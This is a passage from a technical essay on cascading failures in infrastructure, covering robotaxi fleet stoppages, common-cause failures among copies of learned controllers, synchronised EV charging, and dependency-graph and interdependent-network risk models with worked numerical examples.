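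The harm also grows faster than the number of stopped cars. Drivers can go around one stationary car or take another street. When dozens stop in the same district, they may block the other streets too, as well as the tow trucks and staff sent to move them. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspected that a "safe stop" mechanism had been activated in Wuhan, and that its design may not have adequately accounted for a large-scale failure.

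Pulling over is better if the car can still do it. Several US companies told the Senate inquiry that their cars are often designed to pull over, typically at the roadside, when they can't reach a remote agent in time. The Senate report points out that this assumes the car can get there without the agent's help. In Wuhan, the passenger's car on the Third Ring Road eventually left the main carriageway, so it could evidently still move and had somewhere to go. A better fallback might have taken it there two minutes after the fault instead of leaving it in a live lane.

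Pulling over also has limits, because a kerb may have room for one car but not twenty, and a car that has just misjudged a junction may misjudge the kerb too. In San Francisco, however, the cars were able to drive, and over 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on. Many might have crossed the junction and parked if their software had treated a long wait for an answer as a reason to move somewhere safer.

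### Later stoppages

Waymo's cars have blocked streets in San Francisco at least twice since then, for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, dozens got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio park after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (The Machine Record) reports that some ran out of charge and needed towing, and *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that the cars blocked traffic. An electric car's computers and sensors keep using power in a jam. Congestion can therefore disable the cars, which then add to the congestion, and Waymo's new blackout marking could not have prevented that.

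*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams on 18 November 2026 when they couldn't get through flooded streets. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that this time Waymo had tracked the approaching storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and that it paused the service at about 11:00. That is closer to the early withdrawal Koopman had recommended. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere in the city. Withdrawing cars early limits how many can get stuck, but those still on the road need a safe way out of the water.

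## Many copies of one controller reacting alike

Identical controllers can fail at the same time without affecting one another, as the robotaxis in Wuhan may have done. A trained policy is easy to copy, so a flaw in it may be present in every substation, charger or car that runs it.

### How copies come to share a failure

Most trained policies give the same action whenever they receive the same observation, so copies that receive the same unfamiliar readings in a heatwave make the same mistake. Separately trained policies can also share a flaw if they learn from the same records, because none of them is trained on what the records leave out. A vendor may ship thousands of devices with the same default settings and update them all in one night. Even quite different policies can stop together if the cloud service they all rely on goes down.

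Nuclear engineers studied how similar components fail together long before control rooms used machine learning. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on such failures to a 1975 reactor safety study, and explain that a shared cause can defeat redundancy, the practice of installing spare components in case one fails. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, groups components that are similar enough to fail from the same cause, for example because they share a manufacturer, maintenance routine or environment. Copies of a learned controller usually share at least the manufacturer.

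The simplest way to put a number on the risk is the beta-factor model. Let q be the chance that any given copy fails during some period. A share β of these failures comes from a cause common to all copies, and the rest are independent. The chance that all n copies fail is then approximately

β·q + ((1 − β)·q)^n

With 100 copies, q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is negligible, so the chance that all 100 fail together is about one in 1,000. If every failure were independent, the chance would be 0.01^100, or 10^−200.

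An average of one copy fails whether failures are independent or some share a common cause, so an owner who tracks only the average would notice no difference. But the chance that ten or more fail together is about one in 13 million with independent failures, and at least one in 1,000 with the common cause. The common cause also makes spare copies less useful. The chance that two copies both fail is 0.0001 if they fail independently, but nearly 0.0011 at β = 0.1. With a third copy, the chance that all three fail is still 0.001.

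The model is crude because it assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs, as PTC's manual *Beta Factor Model* states. Copies in different places receive somewhat different readings, so a real event might disable only a third of them. More detailed models give a separate probability to each number of failures. Choosing β for a learned controller is also hard. A broken cooling fan affects one device, while a wrong response to a heatwave may affect nearly all of them, so a β based on years of hardware faults reveals little about errors in the policy. The branching measure λ, the average number of outages that follow each outage, can also miss the problem because it counts simultaneous outages as initial ones.

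### When ordinary behaviour adds up

Copies can also cause trouble while they all work correctly, simply by acting at the same time. Suppose n devices each draw a varying amount of power with standard deviation s, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. An r of 0 means that they vary independently, and an r of 1 means that they rise and fall together. The variance of their total is the sum of n variances of s² and n·(n − 1) covariances of r·s²:

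variance = n·s²·(1 + (n − 1)·r)

A car charger that draws 11 kilowatts (kW) a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise draws 1.1 kW on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3 kW. The table shows the standard deviation of the total draw of such chargers, with its size relative to the average total in brackets.

| Chargers | Average total | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 kW | 33 kW (30%) | 109 kW (99%) | 330 kW (300%) |
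| 10,000 | 11,000 kW | 330 kW (3%) | 10,440 kW (95%) | 33,000 kW (300%) |

When the chargers are independent, a larger fleet has a much smoother total load, and grid planners rely on this when they size cables and transformers. At a correlation r of only 0.1, most of that smoothing disappears. If the chargers took turns, r would be slightly negative, and at −1/(n − 1) the total load would not vary at all.

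### Solar farms and data centres that left together

The closest real examples on power grids involve devices with fixed settings. They show how one disturbance can reach many similar devices at once, but they are not evidence of a learning failure.

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused 15 short circuits on high-voltage lines. One of them, at 11:45, lasted only about 42 milliseconds and disconnected no solar farms, but the farms' output fell by 1,178 megawatts (MW). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's grids. Its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) traces the loss to the farms' inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into alternating current.

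Inverters supplying about 700 MW disconnected because they measured a frequency below 57 hertz, although the grid's frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. The short circuit had abruptly shifted and distorted the voltage wave, and the inverters calculated the frequency from too short a sample of it. They were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds, which left no time to repeat the measurement. When manufacturers replayed recordings of the event through their inverters, one model reproduced the error. Inverters supplying about another 450 MW paused because the voltage had dropped below 90% of normal, and they took about two minutes to return to full output.

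The grid operators then searched their records and found eleven such losses between August 2016 and May 2017, including four on the day of the fire. The manufacturer of the inverter model that misread the frequency agreed to make it wait five seconds before disconnecting at low frequency. But WECC, the body that oversees reliability in the western grid, lists further losses in 2024 in *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*. The largest, in March, involved 28 solar and wind units that had been supplying 1,046 MW.

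Data centres can disconnect from a grid in the same way. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a line in Virginia. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Data centres drawing about 1,500 MW switched to their backup supplies.

Most of them did so because of one rule, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Their equipment counted dips in voltage, and after three within a minute it moved the data centre to backup power until staff reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first. Going by NERC's timings, no minute contained more than four dips, so a limit of five would have kept this load connected. Both automatic rules were reasonable on their own, since reconnecting a line usually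 restores it after a brief fault and moving to backup protects computers from an unreliable supply.

PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, recorded another loss of about 1,500 MW in the same area on 17 February 2025 and a far larger one on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts the later loss at about 3,800 MW, the largest PJM has experienced. It began when a conductor pulled out of its fitting on a single line. Preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility, show that 2,970 MW left the grid first and 1,099 MW followed 67 seconds later.

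According to PJM, the first loss raised the voltage, which drove more data centres onto backup power. If so, a common-cause failure started a cascade. This is plausible, but the last two attempts to reconnect the damaged line came 15 and 10 seconds before the second loss and may also have contributed to it. Nobody lost power involuntarily. Frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, protective equipment and operators brought the voltage down, and the data centres returned to grid power within 30 minutes.

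Grid planners have traditionally prepared much more for the sudden loss of a large power station than for the sudden loss of so much demand. In November 2026, NERC and PJM each sent federal regulators proposals on large computing loads (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

In both the 2016 and 2024 events, investigators could identify a number, such as 57 hertz or three dips, that the owners could change. A learned policy would have had no such number, so its developers would have had to retrain and retest it.

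### Learning agents on a shared grid

Controllers that share a grid can also disturb one another. In the one-variable example from earlier sections, a deviation x grows by 10% a step if left alone, and a controller that responds with k = 0.6 halves it at each step. Now let n copies of that controller measure the same deviation and respond at once:

x(t+1) = (1.1 − 0.6·n)·x(t)

The multiplier is 0.5 with one copy, −0.1 with two, −0.7 with three and −1.3 with four. Adding the fourth copy makes the system's oscillations keep growing, although each copy would pass any test run on it alone.

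*Reinforcement Learning for Volt-Var Control* (2021) describes a training method that could prevent this. Each agent controls the reactive power of a solar installation. It first trains with the others inactive and learns when to supply reactive power, absorb it or do nothing. The agents then train together to learn how much each should contribute. In the example, joint training could lead four copies to settle on a k of 0.15 each, which gives the same multiplier as one copy with a k of 0.6.

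Sustained oscillation can also arise without learned controllers. *Decentralized Approach to Detect and Eliminate Flapping Phenomena due to Flexible Resources* (2025) simulated it on a nine-node test grid, with loads that switched on and off to support the frequency. The proposed remedy examines a moving 12-second window and intervenes only if the oscillation persists.

*An Efficient Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for EV Charging Network Control* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Hashemi, 2023) reports simulations in which learned car chargers synchronised. Each charger had its own policy and observed its battery, its timetable and a price that rose with total demand. In one version, each policy trained using only its own information. In the other, each policy trained using the observations and actions of all the chargers, but afterwards still acted only on its own information.

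Three separately trained chargers sometimes charged at full power at once, which raised the price for all of them. Their peak demand was 1.33 times the average, compared with 1.18 for jointly trained chargers. With five chargers, the ratios were 1.49 and 1.30. The published ratio for ten separately trained chargers is 41.24, which must be a misprint, because the accompanying text describes a narrowing gap. The cars in these comparisons all arrived and left at the same times with the same battery levels, so they were more likely to charge simultaneously than cars on a real street.

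Devices can also learn to avoid acting at the same time. *Smart charging of large fleets of Electric Vehicles* (Rate, Le Guern and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 cars on one transformer that could charge only some of them at a time. When too many tried to charge, the simulator disconnected the excess at random. Each car trained for 3,000 simulated days and was tested on another 1,000. On a congested transformer, a simple written rule that charged in the cheapest periods performed worst, because every car chose the same periods. Cars trained with PPO, the method used by many of the grid agents described earlier, missed their target charge less often because they learned to spread out their charging.

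The same study then mixed two kinds of learner. Ten cars used PPO, and ten used linear Thompson sampling, a simpler method that estimates the value of each charging period and tries periods partly at random. When only 30% of the cars could charge at once, the simpler learners quickly found a good solution, but their results worsened as the PPO cars adapted to them. The simpler method assumes that conditions stay statistically the same, and the PPO cars' learning broke that assumption. The PPO cars took about 500 days to overtake the simpler learners. With more capacity, the simpler learners stayed ahead.

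### Whether prices keep devices apart

Cars and home batteries that follow the same electricity price may all charge when it is low. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) found that almost all of 38 simulation studies predicted a new peak in demand during the cheapest hours. But 34 of them fixed the price in advance, so millions of simulated cars could charge in the same hour without raising it.

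Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of which had a car that charged or discharged to minimise the electricity bill. The cars used an optimiser that was given all future prices and did no learning. With fixed prices, the neighbourhood's peak demand rose by 260%, after adjusting for the cars' extra consumption. When extra charging raised the national price, the increase was 5%, because the cheapest hour stopped being the cheapest once enough cars charged in it. In a companion simulation of home batteries, from *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026), peak demand rose by 83% with fixed prices and fell by 6% when prices responded.

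This is a strong objection to the more alarming forecasts of synchronised demand, but it has limits. A national price can't protect a street where far more people than average own such cars. Hirth's model also assumes that day-ahead prices already reflect how the devices will respond. Electricity retailers need not predict this response themselves, because traders who spot the pattern can profit from it, and their trades bring it into the price. But Hirth explains that prices can keep shifting demand back and forth when a retailer announces them in advance to a large fleet of identical batteries. If one hour is slightly cheaper, all the batteries move to it. The retailer then expects the rush and raises the price of that hour, so they all move to another. Differences between the batteries, such as how much each charge wears them out, can prevent this.

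Synchronisation also happens outside simulations. Hirth's battery study cites a British experiment with 708 battery installations in low-income homes on a tariff that was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. The average household's demand peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% higher than its evening peak had been before the batteries were installed. The car study also lists *Herding from uncoordinated smart charging of EVs* (Samende, Akshaya and colleagues, 2025) among the real-world trials that found a new peak. Synchronised devices are most likely to cause trouble under tariffs with hours fixed months ahead, because these tariffs lack the rapid price feedback in Hirth's model.

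### Different software for different devices

An owner could try to prevent simultaneous failures by running several versions of the software. Suppose the owner has 100 devices, and each version has a 0.001 chance of a fault that disables every device running it. If all the devices run one version, the chance that all 100 fail together is 0.001. If they are split evenly among four versions whose faults are independent, that chance falls to 10^−12, but the chance that at least one version fails rises to about 0.004. The average number of disabled devices is 0.1 either way.

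Which choice is safer therefore depends on how many devices the grid can lose at once. If it can survive the loss of 25 but not 100, four versions are much safer. If losing 20 is enough to start a cascade, using four versions makes a cascade about four times as likely.

The figure of 10^−12 holds only if separately built versions fail independently, and the inverters in California suggest that they do not. NERC found that many manufacturers had read "instantaneous trip" in a table of its standard as requiring inverters to disconnect at 57 hertz, when it was meant only to permit this. Most installed inverters also paused at the same voltage limits, whoever had made them. Learned policies could likewise inherit a flaw from a shared simulator. For example, agents from rival teams that train in Grid2Op all miss the effects of their switching on voltage. If a tenth of each version's faults came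 from such a shared source, the chance of all four versions failing together would be about 0.0001. That is a tenth of the chance that a single version fails, but 100 million times the chance calculated for four independent versions.

Diversity also makes testing more expensive. Four versions need four sets of tests, and results like those of Rate and colleagues are a reason to also test the six possible pairs together and to repeat much of the work after every update. Each version also builds up operating experience more slowly, because fewer copies of it are in use. If 100 copies of one version run for a year without a failure, that excludes, with 95% confidence, failure rates above 0.03 per device per year. With 25 copies, the limit is 0.12. These limits assume that failures are independent. A hundred copies that have all been through the same mild winter provide little more evidence than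 one copy about how the controller would behave in a severe one.

Training each controller on data from its own site can also produce different policies, without anyone designing several versions. *Learning a local trading strategy* (2024) compared learned battery controllers at two sites in the Los Angeles area. Prices at the two sites were similar, but the batteries charged and discharged differently, and the paper concludes that large joint spikes are therefore less likely. However, both batteries followed a daily cycle. In a fleet of thousands, even the modest correlation from such a cycle could account for most of the variation in total load.

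## How dependency-graph risk models work

Planners often use a dependency graph to estimate what a blackout would do to hospitals, water pumps and telephones, because they can't simulate every relay and valve involved. The graph's nodes are infrastructures or parts of them, and an arrow runs from each node to every node that needs it. Each arrow usually has a weight, which measures how strongly a failure of the first node affects the second. Some models take their weights from operators' judgements, others take them from trade statistics, and a third kind uses only the pattern of connections.

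### Chains of likelihood and impact

*Risk assessment of multi-order dependencies between critical ICT infrastructures*, by Kotzanikolaou, Theoharidou and Gritzalis, describes a method in which each infrastructure's operator lists the services it depends on. For each service, the operator rates on a five-step scale how likely its own infrastructure is to fail if that service fails, and how much harm this would do. Experts on each sector, such as energy or finance, then rate the harm to society, because operators know their own losses better than the losses they cause elsewhere. Records are rarely good enough to calculate true probabilities, so the likelihood can be a "conditional degree of belief".

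The graph can show dependencies that no single operator would report. In an example with five infrastructures, a health insurer depends directly on a bank, an electricity company and a public data network. It has no direct link to a telecoms provider, but the data network depends on that provider, so the provider's failure could still affect the insurer.

A fixed grid turns each pair of likelihood and impact ratings into a risk score from 1 to 9, in effect by adding their ranks. A very likely failure with very low impact therefore scores 5, the same as a very unlikely failure with very high impact. This makes the score a poor way to compare controllers, because rare but far-reaching errors can do much more harm overall than frequent small ones.

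To follow a failure along several arrows, the method multiplies the likelihoods:

chain risk = L₁·I₁ + L₁·L₂·I₂ + L₁·L₂·L₃·I₃ + …

L₁ is the likelihood that the failure passes along the first arrow, and I₁ is the impact on the node it reaches. Suppose a substation fails, and the failure may spread to a telephone exchange, a bank and a pharmacy, with likelihoods of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 and impacts of 3, 4 and 5.

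| Node reached | Likelihood of getting this far | Impact | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone exchange | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Bank | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Pharmacy | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Whole chain | | | 2.8 |

The pharmacy would suffer the largest loss but contributes least to the total, because the failure reaches it only one time in ten. The total of 2.8 is the risk once the substation has failed. If a learned controller has a 2% chance of causing that failure in a year, the yearly risk is 0.02 × 2.8 = 0.056.

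In *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*, Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016) built this calculation into a program called CIDA and tried it on nine nodes from a power crisis in California. The riskiest chain ran from an electrical substation to gas production, then to units that inject steam into oil wells, and then to the recovery of heavy oil. Its risk was 13.17, of which the first link contributed 7.2. They had to invent the likelihoods and impacts because real assessments are not public.

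By default, CIDA follows chains for at most five arrows, because incident records suggest that failures rarely spread further. The limit also keeps the computing time manageable. Analyzing a random graph of 1,000 nodes took about 20 minutes when each node had one to three links, and five and a half hours when each had four or five.

### Time, common causes and what to protect

The basic formula counts each impact at its worst, however long it takes to develop. CIDA can instead let the impact I(t) grow with the time t since the failure, until it peaks at time T:

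slow: I(t) = I^(t/T)

linear: I(t) = I·t/T

rapid: I(t) = I·log_T(t)

Both times use a ten-step scale, from 1 for 15 minutes to 10 for more than four weeks. Suppose the impact peaks at 9 after four weeks, which is step 9. After three hours, which is step 3, it has reached 2.1 if growth is slow, 3 if linear and 4.5 if rapid. Linear growth adds the same impact with each step, not each hour, so it reaches a third of the peak after three hours, which is less than half a percent of four weeks. CIDA then adjusts these values with fuzzy logic, a set of if-then rules for loose categories such as "low" and "late".

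Timing can change which chain matters most. In the California example, the chain from the substation through fuel pipelines to airports and airlines was the most serious after about 12 hours, but the oil chain was worse at almost every other time. A planner could use this timing to work out how quickly each repair has to happen. The timing is less useful for the fastest failures, because even the shortest step is ten times as long as the 90-second collapse in Spain and Portugal.

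When a common cause affects several nodes, CIDA adds the risks of all chains that start at those nodes and multiplies the sum by the likelihood of the event. If a flood has a likelihood of 0.1 and disables two nodes with chain risks of 2.8 and 4.2, the combined risk is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. CIDA can use map coordinates to find nodes that the same flood would hit. Coordinates don't show which substations run the same learned controller, so an analyst would have to enter a software fault as an event and list every site it affects.

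A planner with a limited budget also has to choose which nodes to protect. In *Using Centrality Measures in Dependency Risk Graphs for Efficient Risk Mitigation*, Stergiopoulos, Theocharidou and colleagues (2015) tested measures of centrality, which rank nodes by their position in the graph. Betweenness, for example, counts how many shortest paths pass through a node, while closeness measures how near a node is to all the others. In random graphs of 50 nodes, they picked three nodes and cut the likelihood on every arrow leaving those nodes by 20%.

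When they chose nodes that ranked high on all the measures together, the risk of the worst chain fell by 8.1% on average and by 31.5% at best. Choosing nodes by closeness and eccentricity, which uses the distance to the farthest node, cut the risk slightly more on average, by 9.1%, but its best result was lower. They recommend starting with all the measures together, although a planner who cares about the typical result might prefer closeness and eccentricity.

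### A graph with AI components

Some newer graphs include AI systems as nodes. In *Risk impact pathway analysis (RIPA)*, Faraji, Mouratidis and Al Zakwani (2026) present a model developed at the University of Essex with LAMAD, an Omani company where Al Zakwani works. LAMAD uses AI to estimate how much oil, gas and water flows from wells. The graph's 21 nodes include these flow predictions and an AI engine, which runs the machine-learning models that produce them.

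Every node starts with a risk of its own. The model calculates it from public databases of software flaws, which record how serious each flaw is and how likely attackers are to exploit it. Node i then passes some of its total risk R_i on to node j:

risk passed on = R_i·(1 − S_i)·(1 − S_j)·w_ij·C_j

S is a node's resilience, its ability to withstand a disruption and recover. C_j is how critical node j is to the whole system, and w_ij is the strength of the link between nodes i and j. All are between 0 and 1. If R_i is 0.8, both resiliences are 0.5, w_ij is 0.5 and C_j is 1, the risk passed on is 0.1. If node j has a risk of 0.4 of its own, its total is then 0.5, and it passes on part of that total. The program repeats the calculation until the totals settle, and ranks whole pathways as well as single nodes.

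LAMAD's flow-estimation platform ranks highest in the case study's main graph results, and its risk rises from 80% to 92% when the calculation includes its dependencies. But the published figures are hard to reproduce. The total risk of the company's metering platform is 65% in one analysis, 81% in another and 96% in a third, although all three appear to use its actual settings. Under the formula, the AI engine should inherit at least about one percentage point of risk from the component that runs its models, but the results table gives 0.21. The text also defines a node's own risk and the pathway score differently from the algorithm.

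Faraji and colleagues conclude that improving resilience reduces risk about twice as much as equivalent changes to the other factors. They raise one node's resilience from 68% to 95%, which cuts the factor (1 − S_j) by 84%, from 0.32 to 0.05. They compare this with cutting the node's criticality by 47% and its link strength by 50%. The larger cut to (1 − S_j) could account for most of the difference in risk reduction.

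For learned controllers, a more serious gap is that the scores cover only deliberate attacks and human error. The paper mentions wrong AI predictions as a fault that can spread, but the risk that a prediction model will misjudge an unfamiliar well adds nothing to its node's score. An analyst could add a failure rate from tests, such as those Jang and colleagues ran on policies for chemical plants, but a single rate would underestimate the chance of failure during a cascade.

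### Losses that spread through trade

The economist Wassily Leontief described an economy with the equation

x = A·x + c

where x lists the output of each industry, A·x is the part that other industries use up, and c is the part that final customers buy. In 2001, Haimes and Jiang adapted it to infrastructure failures in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*. Haimes (2006), in *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems*, explains that the adapted model replaces output with inoperability, q, the share of its planned output that an industry fails to produce:

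q = A\*·q + c\*, so q = (I − A\*)⁻¹·c\*

Here c\* is the direct loss in each industry, A\* is a table of dependency weights, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

Suppose the first of two sectors depends on the second with a weight of 0.3, the second depends on the first with a weight of 0.5, and an accident directly costs the first sector 0.2 of its output. Then

q₁ = 0.3·q₂ + 0.2 and q₂ = 0.5·q₁

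Substituting the second equation into the first gives q₁ = 0.15·q₁ + 0.2, so q₁ = 0.2/0.85 = 0.235 and q₂ = 0.118. The first sector loses 23.5% of its output, more than the 20% the accident destroyed, and the second loses 11.8% without direct damage. Each trip round the loop adds 15% of the loss added by the previous trip, just as each round of line outages leads to a smaller one when λ is below 1.

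The weights come from national accounts. *Modeling interdependencies of critical infrastructures after hurricane Sandy* (Cimellaro, Crupi and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure for the United States. The government publishes a "make" table, which shows how much of each product each industry makes, and a "use" table, which shows how much of each product each industry consumes. Dividing every entry by its column total and multiplying the two tables gives A, the amount each industry supplies per dollar of another's output.

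The last step converts dollars into shares of the supplier's sales. If factories produce $300 million of output and spend 10 cents on electricity per dollar of output, they spend $30 million on it. For a power company with an output of $100 million, that is 30% of sales, so the weight is 0.3. When the factories lose 10% of their output, the power company loses 3% of its own.

In this version of the model, losses therefore pass from customers to suppliers. It calculates what a power company loses when factories close, but not what factories lose when the power fails. Haimes applied the approach to a large power outage and found coal and rail transport among the industries that lost the largest share of output, perhaps because power stations had stopped buying coal. Haimes and Jiang's original model instead treated inoperability as a reduced ability to deliver, which is closer to what a planner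 would want after a controller fails. Prices are a poor guide to that kind of dependency, though, since a robotaxi company, for example, may spend very little on the data link its cars need to get help.

For a regional study, Cimellaro and colleagues compare each industry's share of the region's output with its share of national output. If an industry accounts for 2% of output in the region and 4% nationally, they halve its weights because they assume the region buys the rest from elsewhere. If its regional share is larger, they leave the weights unchanged.

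Many kinds of data can be used to estimate the direct losses. Haimes used census records of where people live and work to study the closure of two bridge-tunnels in Virginia. About 45,000 commuters crossed the river each day, and Haimes assumed that those affected were spread across industries in the same proportions as all workers. The estimated cost to south-eastern Virginia was $110 million a year. A dynamic version of the model also accounts for how quickly each industry recovers. In a study of an electromagnetic attack on the north-eastern United States, restoring power in 30 days instead of 60 saved an estimated $12 billion.

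Haimes lists the basic model's main limits. It is static, it leaves out the possibility of switching to another supplier, and it is linear, so doubling the direct loss doubles every other loss. A linear model can't represent a threshold such as the capacity of a power line. The most detailed national table, with about 500 industries, appears only every five years. Even in that table, a power company's trade with the rest of the economy does not show which substation failed.

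### Networks that collapse together

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in Nature in 2010) analyzes how much damage two connected networks can survive. For example, each power station might need one particular computer to control it, and that computer might need the same station for electricity. The stations are also linked to each other, and so are the computers, but in a different pattern. A node, meaning a station or a computer, keeps working only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected group in its own network. Percolation theory is the study of how networks break apart in this way.

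A small example shows how the damage passes back and forth. Seven power stations form a line in the order 1-2-3-4-5-6-7, and their seven computers form a line in the order 3-4-5-2-6-7-1.

1. Station 2 fails, which cuts station 1 off from the others, so it fails too.
2. Computers 1 and 2 lose power. This separates computers 3, 4 and 5 from computers 6 and 7.
3. Computers 6 and 7 fail because they are in the smaller group, and stations 6 and 7 fail with them.

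Stations 3, 4 and 5 remain, and they are connected in both networks. One initial failure has led to the loss of four stations, but only two would have failed if the stations hadn't needed computers.

For large random networks, Buldyrev and colleagues solved the problem exactly. Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per node in each network, and P the fraction still working at the end. Their equations reduce to

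single network: P = p·(1 − e^(−k·P))

coupled networks: P = p·(1 − e^(−k·P))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the surviving group. A node in a coupled system needs such a link in both networks, so the chance is squared.

The square makes the collapse abrupt. When P is small, the bracket is approximately k·P. In a single network, the right-hand side is then about p·k·P, so a small surviving group can sustain itself if p·k is above 1. In coupled networks it is about p·k²·P², which is less than P once P is small enough. A small group therefore can't survive, and the system drops directly from a large working group to almost nothing.

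Coupled networks with an average of four links per node can lose up to 38.6% of their nodes in the initial damage without collapsing. At that limit, 31% of all nodes are still working when the failures stop spreading, but slightly more damage brings down nearly everything. A single network with the same initial damage would keep 54% of its nodes working. It would shrink gradually as the damage increased and break up completely only when 75% of its nodes had failed. The collapse threshold is exact only for infinitely large networks. In a small network, whether damage near the threshold causes a collapse depends on which nodes it hits.

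Coupling also reverses the effect of hubs, the few nodes with very many links. Hubs help a single network withstand random failures, but in coupled networks a hub fails if its partner does, and the partner may have only one or two links. Among coupled networks with the same average number of links, those whose links are less evenly distributed collapse after fewer random failures.

The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2020) describes how the collapse unfolds near the threshold. The failures first slow down, with only a few more nodes lost in each round, and then speed up until everything fails. A small intervention during the slow stage could stop the cascade, but an operator who sees the failures decline might well think the danger has passed.

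These models take only the pattern of links and the initial damage as input, and they output the size of the surviving group. They don't include line limits, voltages or time in minutes. Valdez and colleagues stress that the models show how systems might behave and don't predict what a particular system will do. Strictly pairing nodes also exaggerates their dependence, since many control centres have batteries and many substations can run for a while without instructions. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a later paper with the same title, also covers networks that only partly depend on each other.

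### Where the weights come from

Expert judgement is the most flexible source of weights, and sometimes the only one. But operators seldom have data about other companies' systems, so Stergiopoulos and colleagues think only a regulator or a sector-wide body could collect enough assessments to use their method. The Essex model makes the judgements more uniform by giving points for six features of each link, such as how directly it connects two nodes and whether a substitute exists. Another feature is the type of link, for which cyber links get four points, physical links three, geographic links two and logical links one. Logical links, which include the human decisions that learned controllers often fall back on, therefore get the least weight.

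Small errors in judgement add up along a chain. Raising every likelihood in the substation example by 0.1 would increase the chain's risk from 2.8 to 3.9, and lowering every likelihood by 0.1 would reduce it to 1.9. An expert can hardly distinguish a likelihood of 0.4 from one of 0.5, so a planner shouldn't put much weight on the order of two chains that score 2.8 and 3.2.

Trade statistics are more consistent and cover the whole economy, but they describe ordinary business. They barely show a backup generator that runs twice a year or a free data service that thousands of controllers rely on.

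Incident records show what has failed together. In a survey of media reports used in the research behind CIDA, van Eeten and colleagues found that energy and telecommunications start most cascades between infrastructures. Records are usually too sparse to give a precise weight for a single arrow. If 8 of 40 recorded failures at one node were followed by a failure at another, the best estimate of the likelihood is 0.2, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.35. News reports also favour large and visible failures, so a likelihood based on them may be too high.

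Simulation can supply thousands of failures, while the records contain only a few dozen. Researchers disable one component after another, follow the consequences, and count how often each of the others fails. Valdez and colleagues describe simulations of the grid in the United States and southern Canada in which only a small fraction of the lines were vulnerable to failures elsewhere. Researchers can use the same kind of data to build the influence graphs that some learned grid controllers use. The weights in these graphs depend on the simulator's rules. For example, models that disconnect all overloaded lines at once give a different distribution of blackout sizes from models that disconnect them one at a time.

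A newly installed learned controller has no incident record, so its weights in the dependency graph have to come from judgement or simulation. Standard Grid2Op runs can't provide those weights because the runs stop before a failure can spread to customers.

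## Whether dependency graphs anticipate these cascades

A dependency graph with doubtful weights can still help a planner if it ranks the most dangerous failures correctly. The best test would be to compare its predictions with many real cascades, but large cascades are rare and few are recorded in enough detail. Researchers have therefore mostly compared graphs with simulations that include the physics of power flow. These comparisons show where a graph differs from a better model, though a real grid may differ from both.

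### Graph measures and simulated blackouts

In 2010, Hines and colleagues compared the two approaches on 40 areas of the grid in the eastern United States, each with 336 to 1,473 nodes, and on a standard 300-node test grid. They removed up to ten nodes at a time and calculated the damage in several ways. One measure, connectivity loss, uses only the graph:

C = 1 − average of (g_i/g)

Here g is the number of generators in the grid and g_i is the number that node i can still reach along working lines. If every node can reach nine generators out of ten, C is 0.1. Hines and colleagues also simulated the cascade that followed each removal. The simulation recalculated the flows with the linear power-flow equation, disconnected overloaded lines and added up the demand the grid could no longer serve.

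Across all simulations in the 40 areas, connectivity loss and blackout size had a correlation of 0.477, so a straight-line relationship between them accounts for about 23% (0.477 squared) of the variation in either one. How closely they agreed depended heavily on which nodes failed.

| Nodes removed first | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Those with the most connections | 0.621 | 39% |
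| Those carrying the most power | 0.551 | 30% |
| Those carrying the least power | 0.288 | 8% |
| Random nodes | 0.210 | 4% |
| Those on the most shortest paths | 0.138 | 2% |

Connectivity loss matched the size of simulated blackouts much better on average than in single cases. By both measures, losing well-connected or busy nodes did more damage than losing random ones. Removing the ten busiest nodes led to an average blackout of 72%, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten least busy. The most damaging attack was on the best-connected nodes when measured by connectivity loss, but on the busiest nodes when measured by blackout size.

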